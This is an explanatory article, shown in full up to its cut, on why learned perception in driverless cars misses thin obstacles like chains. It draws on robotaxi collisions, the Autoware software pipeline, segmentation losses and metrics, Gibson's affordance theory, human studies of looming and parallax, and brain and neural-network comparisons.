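# Why learned perception misses thin or unusual obstacles that humans find obvious

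## How a machine decides that something is in its way

Driverless cars find obstacles with learned perception. Neural networks trained on many recorded scenes turn readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the car's surroundings, which other software uses to choose a path. Cars with these systems routinely handle traffic and pedestrians, but they have also driven into chains, poles and short bollards that a person would have seen and avoided.

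In one such collision, on a partly cloudy afternoon in May 2026, a Tesla robotaxi without passengers turned right into the entrance of a car park in Dallas at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain that blocked the way. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces this account, which Tesla gave to the US road safety regulator. It was daylight, and moderate braking stops a car from 5 mph in less than a metre. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that another Tesla had done the same thing in Austin eight months earlier.

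Tesla's cars rely on cameras, but cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, hit thin obstacles too. One of Waymo's lidar-equipped cars ran into a hanging chain in an Austin car park at 8 mph in September 2025, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on the collision. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars that year over software that led to crashes into chains, gates and other barriers, CBS News reported.

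A person turning into that entrance would have stopped without thinking. They would only need to see that a car cannot get through, even if they didn't identify the obstacle as a chain. Psychologists use the term "affordance" for what a place or object lets a particular body do. Why does a machine with so many more measurements miss the chain, and at which point between the sensor and the brake does it get lost?

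### From the scene to sensor readings

*To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, lists the four usual parts of driving software as sensing, perception, planning and control. Control, which steers and brakes the car along the chosen path, matters little here. The large companies keep the details of the other three parts private, but Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes its design, so readers can follow each step from sensing to planning.

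The car first senses its surroundings. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional geometry, cameras supply meaning (the text of a sign, the colour of a traffic light), and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. All three sensors take samples. A camera pixel that covers both chain and tarmac records a blend of the two. A laser pulse that passes just above the chain comes back from whatever stands behind it, so the resulting point accurately measures that object instead of the chain. The car can stop for the chain only if the chain changes at least some of the readings.

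Software then cleans those readings before any network receives them. A lidar produces a point cloud, with one point for each returned pulse. Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design* describes removing the points on the car's own body and mirrors, correcting for the car's motion, and filtering out noise, for example from rain or insects. An insect appears as a few stray points in the air, and a thin chain may look much the same, so the filter might remove it too.

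### From readings to things that fill space

Perception turns the samples into a description that a planner can use, which can take several forms. A detector outputs a list of objects, each with a box, a category and a score. Segmentation labels every pixel of an image, or every lidar point, with a category. A depth map stores the estimated distance to a surface at each pixel, and a camera-only system can estimate one with a network. An occupancy grid divides space into cells and estimates whether each one is occupied. For the chain, any of these descriptions must show that something solid is there and where it is.

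By default, Autoware runs two kinds of detector side by side, with settings given in its *Perception component reference implementation design*. The main one is a neural network that sorts lidar points into cells 0.32 m wide, over a square reaching 76.8 m from the car in each direction, and keeps objects that score at least 0.35. A chain one centimetre thick takes up about 3% of the width of a cell. An optional short-range network halves the cell width to 0.16 m to detect small objects better. Both networks detect moving things such as vehicles and pedestrians, and they are limited to a closed set, a list of categories fixed when they were built, which is unlikely to include a chain across a driveway.

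The other detector needs no categories. It removes the ground, groups the remaining points that lie close together, and treats each group as an object. This should work for a chain, but the group has to meet several conditions. ROS Index, a catalogue of open-source robot software, shows that Autoware's clustering package has settings for the minimum number of points in a valid group and in each cell. Autoware also drops points that match its stored map, so this detector could miss a chain that was already there when the area was surveyed. The default setup then keeps only groups that lie on a mapped lane, and the mapmaker may not have marked the entrance to a private car park as one.

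Besides the list of detected objects, Autoware sends the planner the raw points that are not ground, together with an occupancy grid. A planner that uses these can stop for an obstacle that no detector has put a bounding box around.

### From things to a path

A tracker links detections from one moment to the next, so that it can recognize an object as the same one and estimate its speed. Autoware's tracker updates matched objects, adds new ones, drops old ones and publishes the result ten times a second. At 5 mph the car covers about 22 cm between updates. The tracker must keep a chain in its list even when the detector finds the chain in one frame and misses it in the next two.

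The planner then compares its intended path with the output of the perception system. Autoware's *Obstacle Stop Planner* lays a detection area along the path. If an obstacle lies in that area, it inserts a stopping point ahead of the obstacle, with a margin that allows for the length of the car's front. According to its description on ROS Index, a related module checks whether the nearest obstacle has suddenly disappeared, so that it can retain the obstacle when detections flicker. For the car to stop in time, the planner must classify the chain as in the way and worth stopping for while there is still room to brake.

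### How the networks learn, and how people score them

Engineers train perception networks on labelled examples. People, or tools that people supervise, mark the right answers in recorded scenes, such as a box around each vehicle or a category for each pixel. The network produces its own answers, and a formula called the loss expresses the mismatch as a number. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to lower that number, and repeats the process with the next batch of scenes.

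For segmentation the default loss, according to *Semantic Segmentation using Vision Transformers* (2023), is cross-entropy averaged over the pixels:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct category at pixel $i$. A confident wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a confident correct one, which adds almost nothing. But the loss is an average over all pixels, so thin objects have little effect on it. In an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, about two million, a chain 4 pixels thick that runs across 500 columns covers 2,000 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. If the network gives the correct category a probability of only 1% at each of those pixels, the chain contributes about 0.0044 to the loss. Raising the probability on all the other pixels from 95% to 96% lowers the loss by about 0.0105, more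 than twice the reduction from getting the chain entirely right.

These numbers are only an illustration, but networks trained with this loss are well known to favour the majority categories, as *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) notes in its review of the field. To counter this, researchers have developed losses that give more weight to rare categories or to the pixels a network still gets wrong. These weights help only if annotators have labelled the chain as a chain, or at least as an obstacle. If they had no category for it and marked its pixels as road, training pushes the network to ignore it.

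Scoring has a similar weakness. For any category, a true positive is a pixel (or an object) that the network correctly assigns to it, a false positive is one it assigns wrongly, and a false negative is one it misses. The standard score for segmentation is IoU, intersection over union, the overlap of the predicted and the true region divided by their combined area:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

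Researchers usually add up these counts over an entire dataset before dividing. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, show why this favours large objects. In one street-scene dataset, they found a car whose front wheel fills around 600,000 pixels and another car that fills around 1,000 in total. A network that labels the wheel perfectly and misses the small car would score 99.8% on the two together. Scoring each separately and averaging the results would give 50%.

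Wang and colleagues recommend scoring by image or by object, and also looking at the worst cases. On one set of everyday photographs, their 15 networks averaged between 46% and 60% when scored by image. On the worst 1% of images for each category, every network scored zero. A network can therefore have a respectable average and still fail completely on some images, and those failures probably include things like a chain across an entrance.

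A detector discards any possible object that scores below a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer chains, but it also makes the car brake more often for things that are not there, perhaps with traffic close behind. No threshold eliminates both errors, so someone has to decide how many false stops to accept for each chain the car would otherwise miss.

### When one network does it all

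The stages above describe a modular system, with separate parts connected by fixed interfaces. Much of the industry has moved to end-to-end driving, in which the whole chain of computation is trained at once and the final driving decision shapes every step before it. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi describe networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

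The label covers different designs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes networks that learn only to output actions from those that also train on perception tasks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many influential systems keep intermediate descriptions, such as occupancy or lists of objects, and differ from older software mainly in training these to improve the final plan. Waymo's system is of this kind. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and learned features, a slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes, and a decoder generates the car's path from both.

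Merging the stages removes some places where a chain can get lost, because the system no longer needs a programmer's rule about cluster sizes between the lidar points and the brake. But training now determines which information passes through the network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that when the decoder predicts the recorded driving badly, the error signal travels back into the encoder, which learns which details about an object help and which it can leave out. A detail that rarely changes what the driver does in the training data generates little signal, and probably few recorded drives include a chain across an entrance. Guan and colleagues list small obstacles and unusually shaped objects among the things that compact, object-based descriptions may miss.

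Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and argues that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the case for an independent check seems strong regardless. How much the check helps with an obstacle such as a chain depends on its inputs. Waymo lists signals for validating paths among its decoder's outputs, so at least part of the check appears to rely on the same encoders and would miss any object they fail to represent.

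### Four ways to fail

A machine can collide with a visible, stationary obstacle in four ways, which need largely different remedies. For example, a denser lidar won't help if the system already detects the obstacle but the planner doesn't use that detection.

1. The object is not sampled. No reading differs because of it, or the differences are too faint to tell from noise.
2. It is sampled but not represented. The readings exist, but no box, occupied cell or other usable feature comes out of them. A group of lidar points that the software discards for being too small belongs here.
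3. It is represented but not recognised as an obstacle. The description contains something at that spot and treats it as a road marking, a shadow or a patch of free road.
4. It is recognised but not avoided. Perception reports an obstacle and the car drives into it anyway.

All of these failures except the failure to sample appeared in one set of experiments. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in the CARLA simulator on pairs of routes that were identical except for one change, such as a type of obstacle absent from the training data. The changes cut the rate of successful drives by 22.8% on average.

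In one group of scenes, large obstacles stood in the lane, clearly visible in both the camera image and the lidar points. In the example that Gerstenecker and colleagues illustrate, TransFuser++, a model that uses both sensors, drew no box around the obstacle and failed to avoid it. It seems that the sensors sampled the obstacle but the network did not represent it. The missing box does not prove this, because boxes are only one of the network's outputs and its internal features may still have encoded the obstacle. This kind of ambiguity is a persistent problem with end-to-end networks.

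In another scene, a wall across the road had a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. SimLingo, a model with a single front camera, treated the printed road as a continuation of the real one, although the wall filled much of its view. It even identified a car in the photograph.

The most surprising failure is when a system detects an obstacle but doesn't avoid it. On a completely blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly marked a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0 did even worse, and its combined score fell by 69.5% when the obstruction was of an unfamiliar kind. Perception can't explain that drop, because PlanT 2.0 is a planner that receives the true position of every object directly from the simulator.

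Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and they tested research models, not the software in commercial robotaxis. The experiments show that learned systems can fail in these ways, but not how often each failure happens on real streets. The Dallas collision could be any of the four failures. Tesla's narrative records the contact with the chain but gives no cause.

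## How people see what blocks their way

The psychologist James Gibson, who coined the word "affordance", gave the most influential account of how people see whether something blocks their way.

### Gibson's theory and the objection to it

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, Gibson defines affordances as what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". His main example is the ground. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties, but whether they are enough for support depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. Similarly, whether someone can climb a step depends on the length of their legs, and a surface at an adult's knee height is too high for a toddler to sit on.

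Gibson applies the same account to movement. A wall or a stream is a barrier unless it has a gate or a bridge. A tree is an obstacle with a path on either side. People steer into openings and away from surfaces that could injure them, and they can see what a thing affords without classifying it. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, whatever it is called. A detector with a closed set of categories, by contrast, has to name an object before it can report it.

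Gibson had applied the idea to cars long before he named it. In 1938 he and Laurence Crooks described a driver as seeing a "field of safe travel", the region of road the car can enter unimpeded, which shrinks and bends around obstacles. What counts as an obstacle depends on the car's body, so a knee-high chain that a pedestrian can step over still blocks a driver.

He also claims, more radically, that people perceive affordances directly. Some features of the structure of light reaching the eye, which he calls invariants, stay constant as the observer moves. If a certain combination of invariants occurs only where a surface will bear weight, a visual system tuned to that combination could detect support without reasoning.

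The best-known attack on this view came from Fodor and Pylyshyn in *How direct is visual perception?* (1981). They argue, roughly, that because eyes respond to properties of light and being solid is a property of objects, seeing that something is solid requires getting from a pattern in the light to a fact about the world. In their view, the perceiver must know or assume a correlation between the two, and using it amounts to an inference, however fast and unconscious. *Determining the primary problem of visual perception* (1992) gives the name "correlation problem" to the critics' charge that Gibson can't explain how perceivers learn which patterns go with which properties.

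Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied on Gibson's behalf in the same year. They read Fodor and Pylyshyn as conceding that people could see affordances directly if laws of nature tied affordances to patterns in the light, and as doubting only that such laws exist. Turvey and colleagues argue that they do exist, at the scale of animals and their surroundings. David Marr, a founder of computational vision research, made a more practical objection in his book *Vision* (1982), which was that even if the invariants exist, detecting them is a difficult computing problem that Gibson had not addressed.

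Each side is probably right about different obstacles. As someone walks towards a wall, its texture spreads across their view in a way that follows from geometry, so a law is plausible there. But no law of optics links a row of poles to a wire. People have to learn that link, which exists because electricity companies string wires between poles. One of Gibson's own examples is also hard to explain by optics alone. He writes that people apprehend what a postbox affords whether or not it is in sight, but no light reaches the eye from a postbox round the corner.

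### Steps and gaps on the scale of the body

Whatever the mechanism, researchers could test whether people judge their surroundings relative to their own bodies. William Warren (1984) showed pictures of stairs to two groups of men, one short and one tall, and asked which stairs they could climb without using their hands. He divided the height of each step by the man's leg length, which he calculated, as OUHSC's *Climbability* explains, by subtracting sitting height from standing height. In centimetres the two groups disagreed about where climbable stairs ended. As a ratio they agreed:

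$$\frac{\text{step height}}{\text{leg length}} \approx 0.88$$

The number matched a simple mechanical model of how high a leg can reach and still push the body up. Warren also measured the oxygen that climbers used and found that they spent the least energy at a ratio of about 0.26. When he asked people which stairs looked most comfortable, they chose about 0.25. So they could tell from a picture roughly which stair would take the least energy for their own legs to climb.

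Warren and Suzanne Whang (1987) did the same for gaps by filming men as they walked through openings of various widths. Both small and large men began to turn their shoulders once the opening was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. Others stood still and judged whether they could get through without turning, and their limit was lower, at about 1.16. Neither ratio marks the smallest gap a body can squeeze through, and a walker who turns at 1.3 is leaving room for sway. Franchak and Adolph (2014) warn that researchers define such "critical points" in different ways, which makes results harder to compare.

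A further experiment suggests that people do this by using their own eye height as a ruler. Eye height stays the same whenever someone stands on level ground, so it can give the scale of anything resting on that ground. Warren and Whang secretly raised the floor beyond a viewing screen, so that observers' eyes were lower relative to that floor than they believed, and the observers then judged narrower gaps to be passable. Leonard Mark (1987) strapped 10 cm blocks to people's feet. The wearers at first misjudged which seats and steps they could manage, but they adjusted after moving about for a while, without practising on either.

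This scaling seems to carry over to a vehicle only with experience. Takahiro Higuchi and colleagues (2004) asked people who had never used a wheelchair to sit in one and judge gaps. The participants underestimated the room they needed, and short practice didn't fully correct this. Karen Adolph (2000) found something similar in babies of nine and a half months, who had been sitting for months but crawling for only weeks. The babies refused to lean out over a gap that was too wide when they were sitting at its edge, but many crawled straight over the edge of the same gap, and an experimenter had to catch them. Babies apparently have to learn about gaps again in each new posture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the affordance is simply there to be seen. Followers of Gibson answer that learning tunes perception to information that was available all along.

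### What movement reveals

Photographs lack much of the information available to a driver. When an observer moves, nearby things move across the view faster than distant ones, an effect called motion parallax. Brian Rogers and Maureen Graham (1979) isolated it by moving the dots on a flat screen in step with the viewer's head. Viewers saw a corrugated surface in depth, although a still frame showed only random dots.

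For a stationary point at distance $d$, in a direction at angle $\varphi$ from the line of travel, an observer moving at speed $v$ sees the point move across the view at

$$\omega = \frac{v \sin\varphi}{d}$$

A driver doing 5 mph, with eyes 1.2 m above the ground, approaches a chain hanging half a metre above the tarmac and 5 m ahead. The patch of ground that the driver sees just behind the chain is about 8.6 m away. As the car moves forward, the chain moves down the driver's view faster than that patch does, so it appears to slide across the tarmac at about 1.5 degrees a second. A crack or a painted line would stay fixed to the tarmac, so the driver can tell from the sliding that this thin dark line is up in the air.

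Gibson gave more weight to another cue, looming, in which the image of an approaching surface expands at an explosive rate just before impact. Together with William Schiff and James Caviness, he had shown in 1962 that rhesus monkeys leap back from a shadow that suddenly expands on a screen, and ignore one that shrinks. David Lee (1976) worked out what a driver could get from the expansion. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers an angle of about $\theta = W/Z$. If the gap closes at a steady speed $v$, the angle grows at the rate $\dot\theta = Wv/Z^2$. Dividing one by the other removes the width:

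$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{Z}{v}$$

This is the time left before contact, and an observer can obtain it without knowing the object's size, its distance or their own speed. Lee went on to show that $\tau$ can guide the brakes. Under a constant deceleration $D$, it changes at the rate

$$\dot\tau = -1 + \frac{ZD}{v^2}$$

A car must decelerate at $v^2/2Z$ to stop exactly at the obstacle, which gives $\dot\tau = -0.5$. As long as $\dot\tau$ stays above $-0.5$, the driver is already braking hard enough.

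Later experiments showed that people don't rely on $\tau$ alone. Patricia DeLucia (1991) had viewers watch two simulated objects approach and say which would reach them first. They often chose a large, distant object over a small, near one that would have arrived sooner, a bias that is unhelpful when the obstacle is thin.

Looming is also a weak cue for thin things. Errol Hoffmann and Rudolf Mortimer (1996) put the slowest expansion that drivers notice at about 0.003 radians a second. At 5 mph, a chain 1 cm thick doesn't expand that fast until it is 2.7 m away. According to Marc Green's review of the research (2000), drivers take about 1.25 seconds to brake for an unexpected but ordinary event, and in that time the car covers 2.8 m. A driver who relied on seeing the chain thicken would hit it. The posts on either side spread apart much sooner, but so do the posts of an open gateway, and Gibson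 warns against confusing looming with the way an opening widens as someone approaches. In this example, the chain appears to slide over the ground behind it nearly thirty times faster than it thickens, so parallax is probably more useful than looming.

The driver first has to see the chain, and people are surprisingly good at seeing thin lines. Selig Hecht and Esther Mintz (1939) found that people could detect a long dark line against a bright, even background when it was only about half a second of arc wide, or 1/7200 of a degree. A chain 1 cm thick covers that angle from 4 km away. A chain across a driveway is visible only from much closer, because tarmac is an uneven background and the contrast is much lower. People are also good at joining separate pieces into a line. David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess (1993) scattered short striped patches at random over a screen and lined some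 of them up along a winding path. Observers could pick out the path even when each patch turned by as much as 60 degrees from the one before. Seeing a chain from only scattered glints on its links is much the same task.

### What infants expect of solid things

Seeing a line in the air and expecting it to stop a car are separate steps. People expect solid things not to pass through each other, and some developmental psychologists think this expectation appears very early in life, perhaps without any learning.

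The most famous evidence is the drawbridge experiment of Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985). Five-month-old babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in its path. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it swung through the full half-circle, as though the box were gone. Babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already lost interest in that movement. Baillargeon (1987) reported the effect in some babies as young as three and a half months.

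Spelke and colleagues (1992) got four-month-olds used to seeing a ball drop behind a screen and come to rest on the floor. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor. When they raised the screen, the babies looked longer if the ball was on the floor, beneath the shelf that should have caught it, than if it was on the shelf.

Critics agree that the babies looked longer but dispute why. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer (1999) argued that babies prefer the full swing because it contains more movement, whether or not the box is there. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen (2000) found that the result depended on how used to the display the babies were, because babies who are only partly used to something tend to keep looking at what is familiar. Marshall Haith (1998) objected more generally to inferring reasoning from a few extra seconds of looking. The shelf experiment is harder to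 explain by a preference for movement, because the ball moved in the same way in both versions.

Neil Berthier and colleagues (2000) rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors. The top of a wall stuck up above the screen and showed where the ball must have stopped. Most children under three opened the wrong door. This is puzzling because if five-month-olds know that a solid wall stops a ball, two-year-olds should be able to use that fact. Defenders of the claim that infants know this reply that searching also requires planning and memory, which develop later.

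Slightly older babies provide perhaps the best evidence that the expectation of solidity guides behavior. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed eleven-month-olds a toy car that seemed to roll through a solid wall, then handed them the car. Many banged it on the table, as if to test whether it was solid. Babies who had instead seen the car float without support tended to drop it. It remains open whether babies are born expecting objects to be solid or learn this from months of bumping into things.

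### Affordances in the brain and in networks

Gibson could not check whether brains treat affordances separately from objects. A group at the University of Amsterdam has since tested this and compared the results with neural networks. Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and their co-authors published the full study in 2025, after two shorter reports that give some of the working details.

*Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023) used 231 eye-level photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, none with prominent objects, people or animals. A third showed indoor scenes, a third natural landscapes and a third built outdoor places. The team recruited 152 people online to label the scenes, and about 22 people labeled each property of each photograph. The labels covered six ways of moving (walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing), as well as objects, materials, scene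 category and overall layout.

To compare people, brains and networks, the researchers measured how different every pair of scenes was by each kind of data. If $x_i$ is the set of answers for scene $i$, the difference between two scenes is one minus their correlation:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j)$$

The researchers built tables of the same form from brain activity and from a network's internal activations, then tested how closely the tables agree. The agreement drops if a lake and a swimming pool produce similar brain activity but very different activations in the network.

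How people think they can move through a place is surprisingly hard to predict from what is in it and what it is made of. The table of affordance labels correlated with the tables for the other properties at 0.30 on average, while those other tables correlated with one another at 0.61. In the second report, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues, 2024), all the other properties together explained only about 20% of the variance in the affordance labels.

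During the brain scans, volunteers viewed 90 of the photographs while they judged possible actions, named objects or did an unrelated task. The 2023 report included 12 volunteers, and the 2024 report included 20. In the early data, affordances matched activity in three scene-responsive brain regions better than any other labelled property did. The full paper, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik and colleagues, 2025), concludes that these regions represent affordances separately from objects, materials, scene category and layout, whatever task the volunteer is doing. In the University of Amsterdam's announcement, Groen takes this to mean that the brain registers possible actions automatically. However, the 2024 report described this kind of representation as task-dependent, with a stronger match when volunteers were judging actions or objects, which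 makes the conclusion less certain.

The networks did worse. In the 2023 report, the activations of three networks trained to classify scenes matched the affordance labels less well than any of the other properties. The 2025 paper also tested networks with other training, including object recognition, and again found a weaker match with affordances than with objects. Training networks directly on the affordance labels brought them closer to people, as did using verbal descriptions focused on actions, but no model matched people fully. In an earlier version of the paper, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, the best match came from combining visual features with the output of a language model that also accepts images.

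Training on the right labels helped, which suggests that part of the gap comes from what engineers train networks to do. Groen explains the gap differently in the university's announcement, saying that people connect perception to experience in a physical world and AI models can't because they exist only in a computer. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't test thin obstacles, because the researchers deliberately chose scenes without prominent objects. If the labellers overlooked a chain across a car park entrance, they would probably still label the photograph as drivable.

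*Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception* studies a task slightly closer to the driver's. Participants drew the paths they would take through each scene, and their paths were similar to one another. Network features corresponded only weakly to those paths or to the extent of the floor, somewhat better to estimated depth, and much better to the objects in the scene.

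Later work has measured how quickly the brain does this. *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found signals specific to affordances within 200 milliseconds of a scene appearing. Artificial neural networks matched the earliest part of the response well, which mostly reflects simple image features, but matched the part that carried affordances poorly. *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* (2026) detected information about navigable routes earlier, at about 110 milliseconds.

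*Navigational affordances emerge stably with brief stimulus exposure* (2026) reviews research in which people who saw a scene for only 34 milliseconds could say with 75% accuracy whether it was navigable. In the paper's own experiment, which asked for the routes through the scene, people could perceive them from about 66 milliseconds of viewing and settled on them by 132. These times cover only viewing, and the brain keeps working after the picture disappears. A driver still needs a second or more to brake, far longer than driving software does, so speed doesn't explain why people are better than the software at spotting chains.

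### A test of vision-language models

The Amsterdam comparison included GPT-4, which is now an old model. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. The researchers gave 18 models and 2,043 people the same 40 unpublished photographs and 15 kinds of question. Three of the 15 kinds were about affordances, the actions a scene allows: what someone might do there, where they could sit, and how to direct a blind person through it.

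Such questions have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how far a model's answers lay from people's. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and calculated

$$\text{HCD} = \frac{d_{HM} - LB}{UB - LB}$$

Here $d_{HM}$ is the typical distance between the model's answers and people's, $LB$ is how far people's answers differ from each other on the same photograph, and $UB$ is close to the largest distance between descriptions of different photographs. A score of 0 means the model's answers are as close to people's as people's are to one another, and a score of 1 means they are about as far from people's as descriptions of different photographs get from each other.

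Models scored 0.18 worse on affordances than on the average of the other four groups of questions. Better prompts improved their answers about emotions, sounds and smells, and what would happen next, but not about affordances. Newer models were not reliably better at affordances than older ones, though the estimated trend was slightly positive.

Rosenberg and colleagues then tested whether the models failed because they couldn't extract the layout of a scene from a flat picture. They gave six of the models a written description instead, with distances and positions spelled out. The average score on the sitting and walking questions worsened from 0.16 to 0.22. People who received the same text and no picture scored 0.11, so the text contained much of what was needed. Telling the models that they were standing where the camera was helped slightly. Another likely cause is that captions in the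 training text rarely mention what someone could do in a scene, presumably because people seldom write down what everyone can see.

The score measures how closely a model's answers resemble human ones, so a model that gave a safe route in an unusual way would score lower. The six models' starting score of 0.16 on sitting and walking is about as good as the 0.18 estimated for general knowledge across all 18 models. This suggests that the gap on those two questions was already modest for the most recent model in each family. The newest models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, which their makers have since replaced. Though weak evidence about what current models can do, the study is decent support for the claim that models learn affordances from pictures and text less readily than they learn names.

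### Obstacles that people miss

Comparisons like these use people as the standard, but people hit obstacles too. Gibson discusses an adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. The frame is visible, and the view through it widens just as it would in an open doorway, so the person steers correctly for an open doorway. Gibson writes that "a little dirt on the surface, or highlights, would have saved him". Babies make the opposite mistake on the "visual cliff", a sheet of strong glass laid over a drop. Many pat the glass and still refuse to crawl onto it.

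Such collisions are common enough for governments to regulate glass. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that hospital emergency rooms treated 73,000 injuries from glass doors and similar glazing in 1975, although many of those people must have seen the glass but slipped or fallen into it. In the first weeks of 2018, several Apple employees walked into the panes at the company's new glass-walled headquarters in California, some hard enough to need medical help. Some staff stuck notes on the glass to warn others.

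Official guidance for buildings in England calls for markings on large glass panes at two heights, 85 to 100 cm and 140 to 160 cm above the floor. It makes an exception where a solid frame or a large handle already makes the door noticeable. The exception relies on people inferring that the glass is there. Most people have learned that a handle in mid-air must be attached to a glass door, and they can make the same inference from a frame with a faint reflection in it or a metal track along the floor.

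Pilots face a harder version of the problem with wires. On a collision course, the point of impact stays at the same place in the view because $\varphi$ in the parallax formula is zero. Looming comes too late, because a wire 1 cm thick, approached at 60 metres a second, reaches the expansion rate that drivers notice only when it is about 14 m away, a quarter of a second before impact. Two eyes don't help much with a level wire, since their views differ only along its length and a plain wire looks the same all the way along. The wire may still stand out against the sky, but it can be practically invisible against trees or a ploughed field.

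Instructors therefore teach low-flying pilots to look for the poles. A line of poles implies a wire, the crossarms show which way it runs, and a pole off to one side suggests a branch line. Where the route allows, pilots cross directly over a pole, because the pole is the highest part of the line they can reliably see. This is the kind of inference Fodor and Pylyshyn meant, and it can fail where the poles are hidden in trees or stand a kilometre apart on opposite sides of a valley.

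Pilots sometimes hit wires they know about. *Wirestrikes Involving Known Wires*, a 2011 booklet from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes crop-spraying pilots who did so, and reports that the pilot knew about the wire in about six out of ten wirestrikes. Its advice is mostly about attention: pilots should survey the field from the air first, avoid distractions, and think again whenever the plan changes. In the terms used for machines, these pilots had represented and recognised the obstacle but still failed to avoid it.

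People sometimes miss chains too. Riders of quad bikes and motorcycles have died after hitting chains and cables strung across tracks, usually at speeds that left little time to spot a thin line against the ground. The driver at a car park entrance has a much easier task, in daylight and at 5 mph, and may have other cues, such as a post on either side or a sign that seems to hang from nothing. Antonio Torralba and colleagues (2006) found that people searching photographs for pedestrians look first at the parts of a scene where pedestrians are likely to be. A driver who notices two posts probably does something similar and looks between them for a chain.

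## Thin obstacles: how wires, chains and poles disappear

A camera or lidar samples the whole scene at a fixed spacing, so only a few measurements land on a chain, whereas a driver can look where a chain is likely to be.

Take a chain 2 cm thick and 3 m wide that hangs level, half a metre above the road and 30 m ahead of a car. The car's camera sits 1.2 m above the road and records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If the 1,920 columns spread evenly over 60 degrees, each degree gets 32 pixels, and the thickness of the chain covers

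$$\frac{0.02}{30}\ \text{rad} \approx 0.038^\circ \approx 1.2\ \text{pixels}$$

The chain is about 183 pixels long in the image, so it fills roughly 220 of the two million pixels, or 0.01%. The table repeats the calculation for shorter distances and adds three quantities discussed below.

| Distance to the chain | 30 m | 10 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness in the image | 1.2 pixels | 3.7 pixels | 7.3 pixels |
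| Share of the image | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Thickness at a stride of 8 | 0.15 cells | 0.46 cells | 0.92 cells |
| Spacing of lidar beams | 18 cm | 6 cm | 3 cm |
| IoU after a one-pixel shift | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The relevant column depends on the car's speed. At 30 mph, a car needs about 15 m to stop under hard braking, plus several metres while the software reacts, so it has to detect the chain from 20 or 25 m away. At 5 mph, the speed of the Tesla that hit a chain in Dallas, detecting the chain from 5 m away is early enough. At that distance, even a chain half as thick would cover nearly 4 pixels of this camera. Too few pixels could explain a miss at 30 mph, but that doesn't explain the Dallas crash well.

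### What downsampling does to a thin line

Regular samples can capture a repeating pattern only if each cycle gets more than two samples. Finer detail turns into a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing causes the wavy bands in photographs of finely striped shirts. A thin, slightly tilted line breaks into steps or dashes that shift as the camera moves.

A network then samples the image again. It shrinks its internal feature map in stages to save computation and to take in more of the scene at once. The stride is the number of input pixels between neighbouring cells of that map. At a stride of 8, the distant chain is 0.15 of a cell thick. If the network kept every eighth row of pixels, it would catch a line this thin about 15% of the time. If it averaged each block of eight rows, it would always keep the line, but at 15% of its contrast. A chain 20% darker than the tarmac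 would then make its cell only 3% darker than the neighbouring cells.

Real networks can do better than this because they apply learned filters before they shrink the map. If a filter responds strongly to thin horizontal lines, its response can fill a whole cell at the next stage, so the chain is not lost. That depends on whether training produced such a filter, and it can also depend on exactly where the line falls. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss (2019) showed that moving an image by a single pixel can change a network's answer. Richard Zhang (2019) reduced this problem by blurring the feature map slightly before each shrinking step, which should make a chain's signal steadier but fainter.

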